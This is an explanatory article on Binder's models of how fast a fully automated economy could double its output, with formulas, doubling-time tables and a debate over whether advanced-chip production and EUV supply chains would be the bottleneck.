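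Binder starts with a simple version. Investors put a fraction *s* of the existing economy's yearly output, *Y*, into a separate automated sector. That sector has capital *K* and reinvests everything it makes, so it would grow at rate *g* without outside help:

*dK*/*dt* = *gK* + *sY*

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after *t* years is:

*K* = (*sY* ÷ *g*) × (e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital, that happens after:

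years to double = ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

With a growth rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of capital per dollar of output, the formula gives:

| Share of output invested in the automated sector | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

Binder's own results are about five years with 13 per cent invested, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, and about 12 years with 0.1 per cent. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth adds so few years because compound growth makes up for a small start.

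Binder's fuller model has 71 industries. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new capacity to build. The planner can't use more of any product than the economy makes, and must keep supplying people with everything they consume now. Machinery and metals double within months, because they are small industries today and the planner can direct a lot of investment into them. Utilities (mainly electricity and gas) grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size.

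| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as it is now | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Equipment runs around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, with a half-year construction delay and half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The last row is the most realistic. Binder puts the first doubling at four to five years under most plausible assumptions. The second doubling takes about half as long, because by then the economy consists mostly of the industries it needs for growth. Demolishing shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

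The model could be too optimistic because it starts with every job automated, which leaves out the time needed to put AI and robots to work. It also starts with today's economy, which may have shifted towards machinery by the time every job is automated, so the model could instead be too pessimistic. Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of Forethought's interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

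The example base avoids most of this delay because it needs only about 1,050 MW, even with metal made from ore, and an economy without people would no longer have to supply homes and offices. But the simple formula gives too short a time for such a small base. If investors spent 0.1 per cent of output on an automated sector a thousandth of the economy's size, the formula would give 1.7 years, which is less than the time it takes to build one fab. This is because the formula assumes that capital starts work as soon as someone pays for it.

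### The dispute over chips

Binder and several commenters on the first article in his series disagreed about whether chipmaking would be the main bottleneck. One commenter thought doubling advanced chip production every year with current technology might be the main difficulty, but that it probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chipmaking needs too small a share of total capital to hold back an economy already organised for growth, even on pessimistic cost assumptions. Such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance.

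His argument works for steady growth. At 0.6 a year, an economy grows 11-fold in four years, so a fab that takes four years to build has to be sized for an economy 11 times as large as the one in which construction starts. At worst, that multiplies the capital tied up in fabs by 11. If fabs were 1 per cent of all capital, total capital needs would rise by 10 per cent and growth would slow by about 9 per cent.

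A commenter replied to Binder that everything depends on whether huge spending can speed up a very complex sector with long lead times, and added that chips might become the limit only after the fourth doubling. The objection is strongest for the first years, because spending now can't make up for fabs that nobody started four years ago. A fab begun on the first day would be ready at about the time Binder expects utilities to double, or years later if toolmakers had to expand their own factories first.

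Chipmakers already struggle to meet demand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has called his company's wafer supply the bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to a report by the think tank CNAS (2026). IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* reports that Christophe Fouquet, who runs ASML, said nobody had built capacity at this scale and speed before. CNAS attributes the shortages partly to chipmakers' caution after losing money by overbuilding in past booms, a concern that wouldn't slow the construction of a base without people.

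AI may be able to remove the remaining limits. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that shortages of skilled people will probably keep the total computing from new chips below 10<sup>36</sup> operations by 2034, though they think a large expansion is plausible. Capable AI workers would ease that shortage. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* grants that AI might do a fab's engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but argues that the supply of EUV scanners would still limit output if there were no humanoid robots to do the physical work.

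Another commenter asked whether only the most advanced chips were the problem, since older ones might be much easier to make in large numbers. Older chips would avoid the need for EUV scanners, but they would use six to twelve times as much electricity for the same computing, and electricity supply is already slow to expand.

Binder's tables can't settle the matter, because the 71-industry version combines chips with all other computers and electronics. An analyst would need to know how much capital fabs, toolmakers and the toolmakers' suppliers each need, and how long each takes to add capacity. The analyst would also have to separate production time from queueing time in delivery times. The most useful single figure would be how quickly the slowest supplier, perhaps the maker of EUV mirrors, could double its output with unlimited money and skilled labour. Binder would probably be right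 if that took one year. If it took three years and the economy had no substitute for advanced chips, computing could not keep doubling every year, however small the mirrors' share of capital.
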